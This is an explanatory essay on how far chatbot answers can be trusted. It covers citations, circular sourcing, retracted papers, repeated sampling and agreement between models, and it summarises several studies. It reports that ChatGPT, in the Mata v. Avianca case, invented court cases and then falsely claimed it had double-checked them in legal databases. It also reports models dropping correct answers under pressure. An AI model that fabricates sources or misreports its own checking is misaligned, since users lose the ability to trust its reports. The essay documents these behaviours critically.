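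*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that bad links do somewhat reduce trust in an answer. In the experiment, 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated each reply. Replies had no citations, one or five, and some citations were random ones taken from other participants' questions. People trusted replies with citations more, but less so when the citations were random. One citation worked as well as five. The result may differ from Li and Aral's because a link taken from somebody else's question is often obviously off the subject, while an invented one can look relevant.

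Participants checked a citation in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 replies that included citations. This probably overstates how much they read, because moving the mouse over a citation to display its web address counted as a check. They had less trust in the replies they checked, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or whether they checked because they already had doubts.

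These experiments measured trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also measured whether people spotted wrong answers. Its 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answers came with an explanation, with links, with both or with neither. Participants could open the links but could not run their own searches. The table gives the share who ended up agreeing with the chatbot.

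| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

An explanation made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Most of that benefit disappeared when an answer had both links and an explanation, as answers from a chatbot with web search usually do. Participants opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time.

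The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the high rates of agreement don't apply to ordinary questions. But the questions do resemble those facing someone new to a subject, who may well find the false answer more likely. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, so checking them was more useful than checking a misdescribed source would be.

People were better at rejecting wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. A reader can spot this error without knowing anything about Brazil, but a newcomer has no such clue when a false answer is consistent.

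### Does expertise help?

None of these experiments compares experts with non-experts, but *VArsity* (2025) provides some evidence about people with partial training. In that study, 30 power-engineering students examined a solution containing three errors, written by ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model. Eleven students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or about 56%.

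These students had studied the subject, and their task was to look for mistakes. A reader who isn't looking would probably find fewer. One student worked through the problem first, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT and didn't know what to do next. Knowledge of the subject helps when it conflicts with the chatbot's answer, but a student who already holds the same misconception has no reason to doubt the answer.

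Patients have similar trouble with medical advice. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people judge chatbots' health answers, found that participants largely agreed with one another about accurate advice. Their reactions to inaccurate advice varied by scenario, with strong scepticism in some and notable agreement in others. This suggests that laypeople recognise some errors much more easily than others, which an average detection rate would hide.

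### How a published error comes back

Suppose a blogger publishes the chatbot's made-up story from earlier that Millard Fillmore pardoned a cousin for mail theft. A podcaster then asks a chatbot whether Fillmore pardoned any relatives. The chatbot finds the blog post through a web search and repeats the story with a link. The podcaster opens the link, sees that the post supports the claim, and uses it in an episode, which a history site then summarises. Someone who later looks for confirmation will find that the blog, the podcast and the history site agree, though all three rely on one chatbot answer.

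Publishing an unchecked answer can lead to circular sourcing, in which a claim's apparently independent support comes from the claim itself. Opening the link is not enough to detect this. The reader has to trace the linked page's information back to a primary source, such as Fillmore's pardon records, or to a page that cites nothing.

False claims about obscure subjects are probably the most likely to return as sources because few accurate pages cover the same subject. A false date for the Battle of Gettysburg would appear beside thousands of pages with the right date, but hardly anyone has written about Fillmore's cousins, so a single blog post with a false claim about them could be the best match for a search.

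Published errors can also enter the text that companies use to train new models. This takes longer, and a single page may have little effect among billions of others, but copies of the page give the model more chances to learn the claim. The model can then repeat the claim from memory, with no link to its source. Since companies train on many of the same pages, several chatbots may learn the same error.

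Green's graphic illustrates the first part of this path. Someone used AI to make an incorrect picture and put it online, and a well-known science communicator found it and showed it to his audience. The error could reach him without his asking a chatbot anything.

Invented references also circulated before chatbots existed. The academic publisher Elsevier used a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article", in its instructions to authors to show how to format a reference. In 2017 Anne-Wil Harzing, a researcher who works with citation data, reported that nearly 400 papers cited it. Many authors had probably just left the example in a template and may never have believed the article existed. Still, editors and reviewers missed it hundreds of times, and its citation count made it look genuine. A chatbot's invented citation can come to look genuine in the same way once a few authors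 have copied it.

### Asking before and after a correction

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether corrections change what chatbots tell people. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months they counted 39 major errors.

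Full Fact lists 33 errors from before it published its articles and six from afterwards. Five of the six are earlier errors that persisted, so the total counts them twice. The sixth is new. Some entries also cover several models that got the same claim wrong. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the figures can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also don't show how often a correction worked.

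Individual cases show that publishing a fact check can lead chatbots to correct false answers. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real gave a correct answer after a fact check appeared. Grok corrected its answer about an AI-generated image of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire, and one Gemini model corrected its answer about a false story involving the commentator Katie Hopkins. Both referred to Full Fact's articles.

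The chatbots still made other errors after the correction. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to recognise a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, but two other Gemini models described the image as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, still gave the wrong date for footage of a march in London. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its new answer wrongly claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

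False pages can also return as sources in a chatbot's answers. Full Fact asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. The model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. Its links led to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact regularly debunks, so anyone who opened them would have found pages that seemed to confirm the claim about the king.

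OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's use of their APIs, which let software send questions directly to a model, instead of the apps and websites that most people use. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retried them.

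The objection about access is reasonable, since an app may search the web or use a different model. But Google's retest is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when fact checks of many of these claims were already online. The retest can't show what a user would have seen on the day a false picture began to spread. Most of the claims also concerned recent images and videos, which are harder for a chatbot to identify than a president's relatives but attract fact-checkers much faster.

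### Retracted papers

Academic journals formally withdraw a paper by retracting it and publishing a notice that explains why. A chatbot with good access to corrections should therefore do well on retracted research. Mike Thelwall and colleagues at the University of Sheffield and the University of Turku tested this in a 2025 study.

Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes a study of 217 papers that had attracted a lot of public attention and had either been retracted or raised other serious concerns. The researchers gave ChatGPT each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to assess the paper's quality. They didn't ask about retraction, because an ordinary user wouldn't. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned that the paper had been retracted or contained relevant errors, and ChatGPT gave 190 of the papers relatively high scores.

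The team also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. According to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*, about two-thirds of the replies were positive, including some about a claim that researchers had disproved more than a decade earlier. Khedkar reports that ChatGPT called a claim false only 1% of the time. Some of the positive replies may have been correct, since a journal can retract a paper for plagiarism even if its findings are right.

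Asking directly whether a paper has been retracted doesn't solve the problem for models without web access. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) clarifies that journals had retracted 173 of the original 217 papers. Thelwall asked three downloadable models about each of the 161 papers retracted before October 2023, early enough for the news to be in the models' training text. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 identified 19, so the models missed between 82% and 88%.

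Many of the wrong replies pointed out that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which was true but irrelevant. When the models recognised a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. They wrongly reported a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable replies about the full journal papers that Thelwall used for comparison, and one of those 55 included an entirely invented retraction notice.

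Thelwall limits his conclusion to models without web search. A chatbot that looks up the paper may find the retraction notice on the journal's page, just as some models found Full Fact's articles. But chatbots don't search for every question. Even when they do, someone asking whether a finding is true may not name the paper behind it, so the search may return an old news story about the finding instead of the retraction.

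### How far a correction reaches

A correction has the best chance of reaching a chatbot's user when it has its own page, repeats the false claim in the words people search for, and is published before the user asks. Full Fact's articles meet the first two conditions. Many creators correct an error by editing the original page or cutting part of a video. This helps later visitors, but it leaves no separate page for a search engine to show someone who asks about the claim.

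A journal can put a correction notice on its own website, but Thelwall notes that readers may still find an uncorrected archived version of the paper or a Wikipedia article that relies on it. Human researchers miss retractions too. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who studies citations to retracted papers, told Khedkar that researchers constantly cite such papers.

When a model answers from memory, a correction published after its training can't affect the answer until the company retrains or updates the model. The retraction study suggests that even a correction published before training may not be enough, because the model may have learned the paper's claim without reliably linking it to the retraction notice.

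Most false answers are never corrected. When a correction appears, it has to reach people who have already acted on the claim or passed it on. Green could remove the faulty graphic from his video, but he could not remove it from the page where he found it or make earlier viewers forget it.

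## Asking the same chatbot again

The easiest way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask the question again. Users who get a different answer know to be careful, but most people who get the same answer will probably trust it more. Whether that trust is justified depends on how they asked and how often the model repeats its mistakes.

### What a repeated answer measures

Researchers call the share of a model's samples that give its most common answer its self-consistency. If *K* is the number of samples and *n* is the number that give the most common answer, self-consistency is

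*C* = *n*/*K*

In a made-up example, someone asks a chatbot two questions ten times each, always in a new conversation. Nine of the ten replies to "Which of his relatives did Bill Clinton pardon?" name his half-brother Roger, and nine of the ten to "What did medieval executioners wear on their heads?" describe a black mask. Self-consistency is 0.9 for both questions, although Clinton did pardon Roger and executioners usually didn't wear masks. A model could learn both answers in the same way, because news reports of the pardon and fanciful descriptions of executioners are both common.

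The ten replies give a rough estimate of the probability the model gives an answer. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Nine hundred out of a thousand would narrow the range to between 88% and 92%. The user would then know more precisely how strongly the model tends to answer that executioners wore masks, but would have no more evidence about whether they did. A developer could also push self-consistency close to 100% by lowering the temperature, which adds nothing to what the model has learned.

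Repetition is still evidence if a model repeats its right answers more often than its wrong ones. In terms of odds:

odds of being right after the repetition = odds before × P(repeated | right) / P(repeated | wrong)

If a model is highly consistent on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, the ratio is 4, and high consistency raises an answer's chance of being right from 50% to 80%. If the percentages are 80% and 70%, the chance rises only to 53%. The ratio depends on the model and the subject, so someone has to measure it on questions with known answers.

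### In the same conversation

This arithmetic doesn't apply when a user asks again in the same conversation, because the first question and answer are now in the input. In a new conversation, the model samples from P(answer | *q*), while in a follow-up it samples from P(answer | *q*, first answer, follow-up). If the first answer cited a court case, the model is continuing text that treats the case as real.

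The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata said a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that" the limit was paused, then asked for supporting case law and "more cases". ChatGPT invented several cases, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

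Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. Willison (2023) reproduces the screenshots in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. When Schwartz asked for the source, ChatGPT apologised for the confusion and replied that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case did exist and was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It added that the other cases were real too. The chat's title refers to pausing the time limit, which suggests that Schwartz had done his research in the same conversation. If so, the invented cases were already in ChatGPT's input when he asked these questions.

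Willison points out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything. When people are asked whether they are sure, they often reply that they have checked, so a model trained on their writing is likely to produce the same reply. Current chatbots can search the web, so a chatbot's claim to have checked may now be true, but a user should look for the page it found.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT's assurances misled Schwartz. In his first affidavit, he implied that he had relied on them. In a later declaration, he said he had asked ChatGPT only after Castel's order of 4 May 2023, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake. Castel counted the change in his account as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also looked elsewhere for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, which was far better evidence of whether the case existed than ChatGPT's assurances. He told the court he had assumed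 the case might be unpublished or hard to get.

Even in a new conversation, a question that names the doubtful thing puts that name in the input again and can have a similar effect. In one such conversation, ChatGPT again accepted "Hunter deButts" as Woodrow Wilson's relative.

The economist Brad DeLong gives a longer example from February 2026 in *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks*. He asked ChatGPT which seven knights fight on the hero's side in *The Hedge Knight*, a fantasy novella by George R. R. Martin. The subject is fiction, but the question has a definite answer. ChatGPT's first list correctly included Robyn Rhysling but put a prince on the wrong side. After DeLong cleared its memory and started again, ChatGPT called the knight Robyn Ryswell, and it used that name in every later list of the hero's side. It added and dropped other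 knights as DeLong questioned them. When he typed out the correct list, ChatGPT told him he was "very close" and changed Rhysling back to Ryswell.

Ryswell was wrong, and the first conversation had given the correct name. Someone who saw only the second conversation might still have concluded that Ryswell was the one reliable name, because it never changed. A chatbot may therefore repeat an answer within one conversation only because an early mistake is still in its input.

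A follow-up can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Dev, Panda and Shrivastava (2025) found that repeating "Think again" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash by about 10% over nine turns. Combining the prompt with a reworded question lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku by 7.5%. Both models are old, and models differ a lot in how they respond to pressure. But "Think again" gives a model no new information, and it may suggest that the user was unhappy with the first answer. Mike Caulfield (2025), who developed a widely taught method for checking online information, ran what he called a very minimal test of "Are you sure?" and concluded that it is a bad follow-up.

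### In a new conversation

Starting a new chat removes the earlier answer from the input, unless the chatbot carries over memories of previous chats. DeLong wiped ChatGPT's memory for this reason. The user should also keep the question neutral.

Asking the same question in new conversations is a good way to expose guesses. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai when asked three times, an obvious warning to the user. When Willison asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, for a complete summary of *Varghese*, it sometimes wrote a realistic fake and sometimes apologised that it couldn't find any information. A lawyer who had asked several times would probably have seen both replies.

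Ten matching replies are harder to interpret. Kaihua Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026) reports a large test of how often such replies are correct. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course put questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano. Each person compared either two of the models or mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They collected 50 replies each time they tested a question, for a total of 265,000 replies to 394 questions.

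Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rest came from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Ding counted a model as right if its most common answer was right. The table shows the GPQA results. The last column is calculated from Ding's rounded figures, so it may be off by a point or two.

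| Model | Reached at least 80% agreement | Wrong when it did | Wrong when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

For every model, an answer was more likely to be right when agreement was high. But GPT-4.1, the largest and most consistent of the three, was wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 40 of its 50 samples agreed. It was also no more accurate overall than mini, getting 48% of the GPQA questions right against mini's 52%. These figures imply that GPT-4.1 reached that level of agreement on about 83% of the questions it got right and 71% of those it got wrong. The ratio is only 1.2, so strong agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

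Ding also calculated the rank correlation between self-consistency and being right, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and higher the more closely they go together. It was positive for every model on both tests but never strong, ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for mini on AIME.

Many of the wrong answers recurred when different people asked the question, as well as when it was sampled again. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every runner who tried them, even though the runners had written their own prompts. On two questions whose correct answer was B, every runner most often got C, with more than one model. On questions like these, a user who asked a friend to try the same chatbot would have got the same mistake.

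Some of this agreement had nothing to do with the content of the options. Ding reshuffled the options for 48 GPQA questions and found that the models chose D too rarely, whatever it contained. Mini's most common answer had the same content across the orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's for 56%. People asking about history rarely offer four lettered options, but the result suggests that rewording a question is a stricter test of an answer than repeating it word for word.

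### How far Ding's results apply

The runners did not record the exact model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 in May 2026 with known versions, on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, and the two were equally accurate.

A small check on Anthropic's models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, high-agreement answers were wrong only 20% of the time, and the correlation was 0.74, higher than for any of the GPT-4.1 models. Ding drew only ten samples per question and couldn't control the temperature. Still, the Sonnet result shows that self-consistency can be a fairly good guide for some models, though users have no easy way of knowing which ones.

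The main study covers one company's models, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. Ding tested no models trained to reason before replying, except in the small Claude check. Some GPQA questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer, which would make the models look worse than they are. The biggest limit for historians and litigants is the subject matter. Models tend to repeat the same faulty reasoning on hard science and mathematics questions, while a question about an obscure person's birthday often produces scattered guesses.

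Evidence from short factual questions is more encouraging. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and decline to answer if the two answers conflicted. About 13% of the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 28% when it answered only once. This method removed roughly two-thirds of the false answers. A podcaster who did the same would catch many errors, but might then trust the remaining ones more because the chatbot had repeated them.

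### Errors that vary and errors that don't

Counting matching answers is simple when they are letters or numbers. Prose is harder, because "Adams died on 4 July 1826" and "His death came on Independence Day in 1826" are the same answer in different words. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping samples by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues built on it in the journal *Nature* in 2024. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, and a language model can judge whether they do. If *p*ᵢ is the share of samples in group *i*, the entropy is

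*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

It is zero when every sample means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread out. Suppose ten replies about a senator's wife give five different maiden names, twice each. Then *H* is log₂ 5, or about 2.3, and software could warn the user that the model is probably guessing. (The full method also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers.)

For the nine replies about masks and one that disagrees, *H* is about 0.47. It is the same for the nine replies that name Roger Clinton and one that gives another answer. The method measures only how the answers are spread, so it can't distinguish a widespread myth from a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. It will miss an error that the model has learned thoroughly, or a condition that is always left out of a true answer.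 For example, ten replies that a Spanish citizen needs no visa for Puerto Rico could all omit the required travel authorisation.

A chatbot can also repeat an invented fact when asked again. Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* describes an example from Soundslice, a service that scans sheet music. In 2025 its co-founder Adrian Holovaty noticed that people were uploading guitar music typed out as plain text because ChatGPT had told them Soundslice could read it. It couldn't at the time, though Holovaty later built the feature. ChatGPT had given the same false answer to separate users in separate conversations, so any one of them who had asked again might well have got it again.

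Willison also quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who kept adding the commands that AI agents wrongly assumed his software had, until nearly every guess worked. This was possible only because the guesses were fairly predictable. The same predictability is dangerous when a model invents the name of a software package, because an attacker who sees the name recur can publish malicious code under it. Holovaty could add a feature to his software, but an invented pardon can't be made real afterward.

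### Taking a vote

Developers often draw several samples and keep the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. Ding accepts as well established that this majority voting improves accuracy. It does so by filtering out occasional wrong answers. For example, if a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of five samples is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time.

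Voting reduces accuracy just as efficiently when each sample is more likely to be wrong than right. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 32% of the time and the majority of 25 only 15%. Voting makes the user more likely to see the answer the model gives most often, so it raises overall accuracy when the gains on questions where that answer is right exceed the losses on questions where it is wrong.

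When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can be the most common even if it appears in less than half the replies. If a model names the correct treaty in 40% of replies and spreads the rest evenly over six others, a single reply is usually wrong, but the most common answer across many replies will almost always be right. This is a good reason to ask about a date or a name several times. To compare long answers about Wilson's family, a user first has to break them into separate claims, and few people will do that by hand.

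Agreement also helps developers decide how many samples to take. In a simulation with the runners' data, Ding stopped sampling once the answers had clearly converged. Stopping early used 60% fewer samples and left the error rate unchanged, because the skipped samples would rarely have changed the result.

### Asking for the evidence

Asking a chatbot for evidence can help more than asking it to repeat its answer, because a chatbot with web search may then find pages it hadn't looked for. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield reports more than a thousand tests of follow-up questions in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, even one as simple as "What should a person know about this issue?" For checking claims, he found that asking for the evidence for and against them was most useful.

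One of Caulfield's examples begins with a social media post arguing that Bowlero, a company that buys bowling alleys, was driving out local leagues. AI Mode's first reply largely restated the post. Caulfield then asked for the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play. The new reply also included the company's case, such as the claim that one busy Saturday can bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over a year.

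Another example concerns a photograph said to show Shirley Slade, an American pilot in the Second World War. According to Willison's summary, AI Mode usually recognised that the photo was misattributed but occasionally accepted the attribution, so a single answer was unreliable. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against its being a real photo of Slade, the reply first described "compelling evidence" on both sides, then firmly concluded that the photo was fake. A user who read only the beginning would have thought the question was unresolved. Asking for evidence on both sides carries this risk whenever one side is simply wrong.

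The kau.sh blog post *sorting prompt* quotes Caulfield as writing that a second pass "almost always leads to a better result", as long as the user doesn't push for a particular answer. That seems to conflict with the finding that "Think again" made answers worse. The most likely explanation is that his follow-ups gave a search-based system something new to look for, while "Think again" did not.

Caulfield's evidence is useful but informal. He graded the answers with an automated rater he built himself, and gives no figures for how much they improved. He did the work while helping Google with teaching materials for AI Mode. In a comment that appears to be his, he says he tested only claims that someone had already made, though he thinks the method would also work for open questions. A non-expert researching a script often starts with an open question. The simplest solution is to pick a claim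 from the first answer and ask for the evidence on it.

Without web search, asking a chatbot for citations can make things worse. Naboulsi found that it led post-trained models to invent more of them, and *Mata* shows how convincing the inventions can look. When Castel ordered copies of the missing cases, the lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The excerpts named real judges and had docket numbers, but the docket number on *Varghese* belonged to another case. *Varghese* began as a claim over one man's death and turned into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. It also cited other cases that didn't exist, and another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

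A reply with links at least gives the user sources to check. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes a class exercise on a kiss between two soldiers in the 1927 film *Wings*, which people often call the first gay kiss in mainstream cinema. When asked to read the scene as a historian would, AI Mode suggested other interpretations, such as the closeness of men in the trenches and the exaggerated acting of silent films. Students then look for research on each idea. Caulfield tells them that they always eventually need to ground a claim outside the chatbot. He applies the same rule to Bowlero's $60,000 Saturday. Many of the links in that reply went to Reddit, so anyone planning to share the figure should first find out where it came from.

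## Asking several chatbots

Someone who doubts an answer from ChatGPT can ask Gemini the same question and treat a matching reply as a second opinion. This is usually a better check than asking ChatGPT again, but probably less reliable than most people assume, because different models often make the same mistakes.

Suppose two people watch a car crash from opposite ends of a street, and both say the driver ran a red light. Either could be mistaken, but something that misled one, such as the sun in her eyes, probably wouldn't mislead the other, so their agreement is strong evidence. If both only heard about the light from the same shopkeeper, the second statement adds almost nothing, even though both are honest. A second witness who agrees adds evidence only to the extent that she wouldn't make the same mistake as the first.

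Two sources have independent errors if a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. Two chatbots usually fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. Error correlation measures how much more often two models are wrong on the same questions than chance would produce.

### What two matching answers are worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study a simple version of this check, in which two models each judge whether the same claims are true. False agreement is the event in which both accept the same false claim. Its rate is

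*FA* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*FA* is the share of false claims that both models accept. The first model accepts a share *p*₁ of the false claims, and the second accepts a share *p*₂. The correlation between their errors is *ρ* (rho), which is 0 if the errors are independent, 1 if the models accept exactly the same false claims, and negative if they tend to accept different ones.

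The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1%. The second term is the extra overlap that occurs when the models' errors are correlated. It is the correlation multiplied by both models' standard deviations, which measure how much the outcomes vary. For an event with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

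How often two models accept the same false claim can vary widely, even when their individual error rates stay the same. Gorbett and colleagues point out that if one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and 5% if the first model accepts every false claim that the second does.

A user needs a different number, which is the chance that a claim is false when both models have accepted it. That also depends on how many of the claims are false to begin with and how often both models accept the true ones. Suppose that half the claims are false, that each model accepts 90% of the true ones, and that *ρ* is 0.25 for true and false claims alike. (Gorbett and colleagues measured about 0.25 for models' text outputs on false claims. Using it for true claims as well is a simplification.)

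In the first example, each model accepts 10% of false claims, and both accept 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 3.25% of them. By the same formula, both accept 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 83.25% of true claims. Since true and false claims are equally common, a claim that both models accept has a 3.25/(3.25 + 83.25), or about 3.8%, chance of being false.

In the second example, each model accepts 60% of false claims, as might happen on an obscure subject. The share of false claims that both accept is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 42%, and 42/(42 + 83.25), or about 34%, of all the claims that both accept are false. The table gives the chance that a claim is false in each situation.

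| What the user sees | Each model accepts 10% of false claims | Each model accepts 60% of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| One model accepts the claim | 10% | 40% |
| Two models accept it, *ρ* = 0.25 | 3.8% | 34% |
| Two models accept it, errors independent | 1.2% | 31% |
| One accepts it and the other rejects it, *ρ* = 0.25 | 50% | 73% |

Agreement has some value. In the first example, a second model's agreement cuts the risk from one in ten to about one in 26, although independent errors would have cut it to about one in 80. In the second, the risk falls only from 40% to 34%, and it would have fallen little further even if the errors had been completely independent. Agreement is therefore least useful where the models are weak, and newcomers to a subject have little idea how weak the models are on it.

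Users can learn more from disagreement between chatbots than from agreement. If Gemini rejects a claim that ChatGPT accepted, the claim has at best an even chance of being true in these examples, and on the obscure subject it is probably false. If a podcaster asks two chatbots for the maiden name of a senator's wife and gets two different names, she learns that at least one is wrong.

### How often models share mistakes

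*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In one collection, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

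Chatbots' wrong answers match more often than random choice would predict, partly because the wrong options in a question are rarely equally tempting. If a question about what executioners wore offered a black mask, a crown and a bishop's mitre, people who got it wrong would also mostly choose the mask. A user who gets the same wrong answer from ChatGPT and Gemini is harmed just as much, whatever the reason they agree.

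Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after controlling for who developed them. This is a problem for people who want a second opinion, because they will sensibly choose another good chatbot. However, more accurate models also make fewer mistakes in total, so two strong chatbots won't necessarily agree on more falsehoods than two weak ones, even though their mistakes overlap more.

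Chatbots from different companies can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Such a close match is hard to explain unless the models have something substantial in common, but a user who compared them would have seen only the same answer from two different companies.

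Choosing chatbots from different companies may do little to reduce false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models from five families, or lines of related models such as Meta's Llama. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from each model's internal activity, rather than its replies, whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, false agreement was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

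This helped so little because the correlation affects only the formula's second term, which made up about half of the false agreement, and the reduction was modest. Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family. These figures may not apply to chatbots' written answers, but they suggest that a user gains more from a second chatbot that is accurate on the subject than from one that is just from a different maker.

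Gorbett and colleagues also tested text outputs by measuring the probability each model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They paired every claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true, and adjusted for the models' tendency to favour "Yes". On three of the datasets, when a typical pair of models accepted the same claim, that claim was false between 8% and 37% of the time, depending on the dataset. For simple facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, the figure was below 3%. The two worked examples differ in roughly the same way, although the three harder datasets tested reading and the tone of film reviews, not obscure history.

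Users can also check a chatbot without outside knowledge by asking about opposite claims in separate conversations. For example, they can ask whether medieval executioners usually wore masks, and then whether they usually showed their faces. If the chatbot says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. In the adjusted text outputs, between 30% and 78% of false agreements showed up as contradictions of this kind, with both models accepting both opposites, but the others mostly didn't. The check misses errors that are consistent, as when a model accepts the claim about masks and rejects the one about bare faces. It will also find fewer errors in models that contradict themselves less.

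People sometimes ask one chatbot to mark another's work. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the marker scored above their true accuracy, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the marker counted as correct. The method also underrated models that were more accurate than the marker. Likewise, if a podcaster asks Gemini to correct ChatGPT, Gemini may accept a mistake that both make or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

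### Asking more than two

A cautious user might ask five or nine chatbots instead of two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

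To express the overlap in the models' errors, Kohli borrows a formula from survey research. If *k* models have an average error correlation *r*, they are worth

*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. By the same formula, two models are worth 1.4, three are worth 1.7, and no number of models with that correlation can be worth more than about 2.6. A user who has already asked three chatbots gains little from opening a fourth.

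The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

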